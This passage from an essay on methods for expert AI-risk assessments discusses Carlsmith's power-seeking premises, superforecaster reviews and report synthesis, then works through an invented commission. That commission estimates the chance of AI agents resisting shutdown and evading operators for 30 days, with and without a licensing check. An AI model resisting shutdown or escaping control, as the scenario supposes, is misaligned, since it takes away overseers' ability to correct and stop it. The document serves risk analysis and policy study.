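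The superforecasters put the probability of the last premise, that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, at 40 per cent, while Carlsmith put it at 95 per cent. This gap partly reflects a disagreement about values. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith points out that the premise is substantially a question of philosophy and ethics. An assessment should separate judgements like this from its forecasts, so that readers can make them for themselves.

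### Why the question stayed open

The reviewers sometimes understood the premises differently. Several wanted clearer definitions of planning or strategic awareness, and one superforecaster gave separate sets of figures for two meanings of "strategic awareness". Another reviewer may have based their answers on a misreading of the last premise.

Soares and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected to the list of premises itself. They worried that a long chain of premises lowers the estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and forget how much the earlier steps imply about the later ones. Carlsmith acknowledged this danger, and also that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, which makes the product of their probabilities a lower bound. As a check, he reworked the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, though he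 admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six.

The superforecasters' figures give some support to this worry. The product of their median answers is 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the 1 per cent they gave for the whole argument. The gap doesn't prove that the chain distorted their estimates, because the product of several medians generally differs from the median of the products.

Cost was probably not the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters' work, which also included predicting when human-level AI might arrive. The forecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith then changed his view only somewhat, because he didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and had already allowed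 for other thoughtful people being less worried.

Nobody was assigned to combine the reviews into a joint answer, but someone in that role might have failed too. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a project that brought together forecasters who were concerned about AI and others who were sceptical. The concerned group thought it would learn most from progress in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics were more interested in whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI systems would be observed seeking power in harmful ways. Answering one group's questions would often have left the other unpersuaded, so an assessment needs to investigate both sets of questions.

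All these figures predate the AI systems of 2026, so they are now more useful for showing where people disagree than as forecasts. They also suggest how to choose between dividing a question by discipline and dividing it by argument. Dividing by discipline makes it easier to recruit authors and keeps specialists on subjects they know, but questions that fall between chapters may go unanswered. Dividing by argument shows how the chapters must fit together, but commits everyone to one version of the argument. Different authors may also break the same argument into different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for instance, has a separate step for whether AI systems know they are in training, which Carlsmith's list lacks.

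A sponsor can use both methods by listing the steps first and then deciding which disciplines each one needs.

### Before the chapters are written

The sponsor should put an answerable question in writing, which President Hoover's committee on social trends never had. A question about losing control of AI needs a definition of loss of control, a date and a decision that the answer will inform. A precise question leaves things out. The Surgeon General's committee on smoking, for example, left out what the government should do. A sponsor who doesn't understand AI may ask the wrong question, so experts should have a few weeks to propose changes to the wording.

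The date a question asks about affects how much people disagree. In the project with concerned and sceptical forecasters, the groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the risk of existential catastrophe. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, they gave medians of 40 and 30 per cent. Experts will probably disagree more about 2035 than about the distant future, but forecasts of the distant future are of little help to a legislature.

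The next task is to map the steps needed to reach an answer and show which chapters will cover each one. If the dam group had drawn such a map, someone would have noticed much earlier that the cost of the fish pass was not being estimated. Drawing the map takes time and forces experts to commit themselves before they have studied the evidence. It also gives considerable power to whoever chooses the steps. Publishing the map for comment would help, as would adding a row for routes to disaster that the other steps don't cover.

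The chapter teams also need shared definitions, dates and assumptions about the pace of AI progress. Without them, the chapters may contradict one another, as the food and fisheries projections in Global 2000 did. But experts disagree so much about AI progress that choosing one forecast could largely decide the answer. The teams could instead work with two or three scenarios, including one in which progress stalls and one in which it accelerates. Each scenario adds work for every team, so the list has to stay short.

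### Turning the chapters into an answer

An integrator needs time to reconcile the chapters and the authority to send them back to their authors. Among the American technology assessments of the 1970s, the fragmented reports tended to come from teams whose members had stopped talking to one another by the end. Reserving a third of the schedule for the synthesis would make this less likely, but it would leave less time for research, and the sponsor would have to pay the chapter authors until the end. Because one person can't master five disciplines, the integrator should lead a small core team from different fields and make the final decision.

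Chapter authors should sign every summary sentence that relies on their work. This might have stopped the UN panel's summary from going further than its section on governance. Collecting signatures is slow, and authors may use the procedure to protect their own subject or insist on vaguer wording. To limit such misuse, the rules could require authors who refuse a sentence to cite a passage it contradicts or a condition it leaves out.

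Signatures don't reveal what the summary omits, so people who did not help write it should review it separately. They should compare it with the sponsor's question and the chapters, and ask which findings are missing and which would reverse the conclusion if they were different. The Reactor Safety Study received this kind of review only after its summary had circulated for nearly three years. A few people could check a ten-page summary in two weeks. AI may change in that time, but a two-week delay matters much less than publishing a misleading answer.

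The report should also record dissent. This would have helped readers of the UN panel's July report see how far its members disagreed about loss of control. However, recording dissent makes a report longer and can make a well-supported finding look more doubtful than it is, especially if an industry encourages a few experts to object. Morse and colleagues would include "all credible positions", but somebody has to decide which positions are credible. It would be better to require dissenters to give their evidence, disclose their financial interests and state how their view would change the answer. In the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the Irish representative recorded a concern that the tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. A complaint about tone is hard to use unless it also identifies the findings that should be reworded.

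### Deadlines and unpublished evidence

The delivery date should depend on when the sponsor has to decide. The acid rain program scheduled its final assessment too late to influence the law much. Working backwards from a vote may mean leaving out studies that are nearly finished. It also lets a sponsor who dislikes scrutiny set an impossible deadline, so the authors should agree to the timetable before they start. A short update just before the vote, like the six-month updates that Morse and colleagues recommend, could cover new evidence without reopening every chapter.

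Companies that develop advanced AI own much of the latest evidence about it. Pouget and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* initially had no way to use confidential data. They suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the national AI safety institutes, could collect test results and other information from companies, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. Laws could both require companies to report accurately and protect them from some of the legal consequences of doing so.

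Companies might still share only what makes them look good, or stop cooperating with authors who criticise them. Outsiders also can't check a conclusion that depends on confidential evidence, so the authors could publish their estimate with and without that evidence. Morse and colleagues would bar anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the committee that writes the annual report, but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. That seems sensible, because people who have built AI systems know things the others don't, and the rest of the group can outvote them.

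### An invented commission

Suppose a parliament will vote in January 2028 on whether companies need a licence to run AI agents that can rent computers. In January 2027 it commissions a report, due that November, on this question: what is the chance that people will lose control of an AI system by the end of 2035, and how much would requiring the licence reduce that chance? The parliament defines loss of control as an AI agent acting against its operators' instructions for at least 30 days, despite efforts by the operators and governments to stop it.

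The integrator has a background in engineering and works with a lawyer and an economist. Before any chapters are written, they agree this map with the authors:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Main chapter | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can carry out month-long projects without help | Machine learning | Economics, on future investment |
| Companies let such agents rent computers | Economics | Law, on who pays if an agent causes damage |
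| At least one agent tries to avoid shutdown | Machine learning | Security, on evidence from past incidents |
| Attempts to stop it fail for 30 days | Security | Political science, on cooperation between governments |
| The licence changes one of these steps | Law | Political science, on whether companies would move agents abroad |
| People lose control in some other way | Integrator | All five chapters |

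The numbers that follow are also invented. The chapter authors estimate the chances of the first three steps at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.36. The security authors then estimate a 0.05 chance that attempts to stop the agent will fail. The answer appears to be 0.36 × 0.05, or about 2 per cent.

But the security chapter assumes that a person will approve every computer an agent rents, which makes it hard for the agent to spread. The economics chapter gives a 75 per cent chance that companies will drop this check before 2035 because it slows the agents down. Each chapter makes sense alone, but their assumptions conflict. This matters for the parliament's decision because the licence would make the check compulsory, which would achieve nothing if companies were going to keep it anyway, as the security chapter assumes.

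The integrator takes the economists' forecast to the security authors. They accept it and estimate that, without the check, attempts to stop an agent would fail 30 per cent of the time. The lawyers confirm that the licence could require the check, and the political scientists see a 20 per cent chance that companies would avoid it by moving their agents abroad. The integrator can now compare the two options:

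| | Without the licence | With the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that agents operate without the check | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Chance that attempts to stop an agent fail | 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.24 | 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Chance of losing control by the end of 2035 | 0.36 × 0.24 = 0.09 | 0.36 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

Two of the six machine learning authors disagree with the figure of 0.5 for an agent trying to avoid shutdown. They think developers will train this behaviour out of nearly all agents, and put the chance at 0.1. The synthesis reports both the conflict and the dissent:

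> We estimate that the chance of people losing control of an AI system by the end of 2035 is 9 per cent without the licence and 4 per cent with it. Our security authors first assumed that a person would approve every computer an agent rents. Our economists expect most companies to drop this check, so the security authors have revised their estimate. Two of our six machine learning authors think agents are much less likely to resist shutdown, and they put the chances at about 2 per cent without the licence and 1 per cent with it. These figures do not include ways of losing control outside our map.

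Before signing the summary, the political scientists object that the 4 per cent figure depends on neighbouring countries passing similar laws, a condition stated in their chapter. The integrator adds the condition. The reviewers then ask what would reverse the finding that the licence reduces the risk. The integrator adds that the licence would make no difference if the chance of companies moving their agents abroad were 75 per cent instead of 20.

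The machine learning authors also relied on confidential test results that a national AI safety institute had collected from developers. Without those results, the majority would have estimated the chance of an agent resisting shutdown at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The overall risk would then be 7 per cent without the licence and 3 per cent with it, and the report includes these figures for readers who don't trust the companies' data.

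The commission doesn't recommend a vote either way. Members of parliament still have to weigh the lower risk against the cost of the licence, and someone who agrees with the two dissenters may reasonably think a reduction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent isn't worth it.
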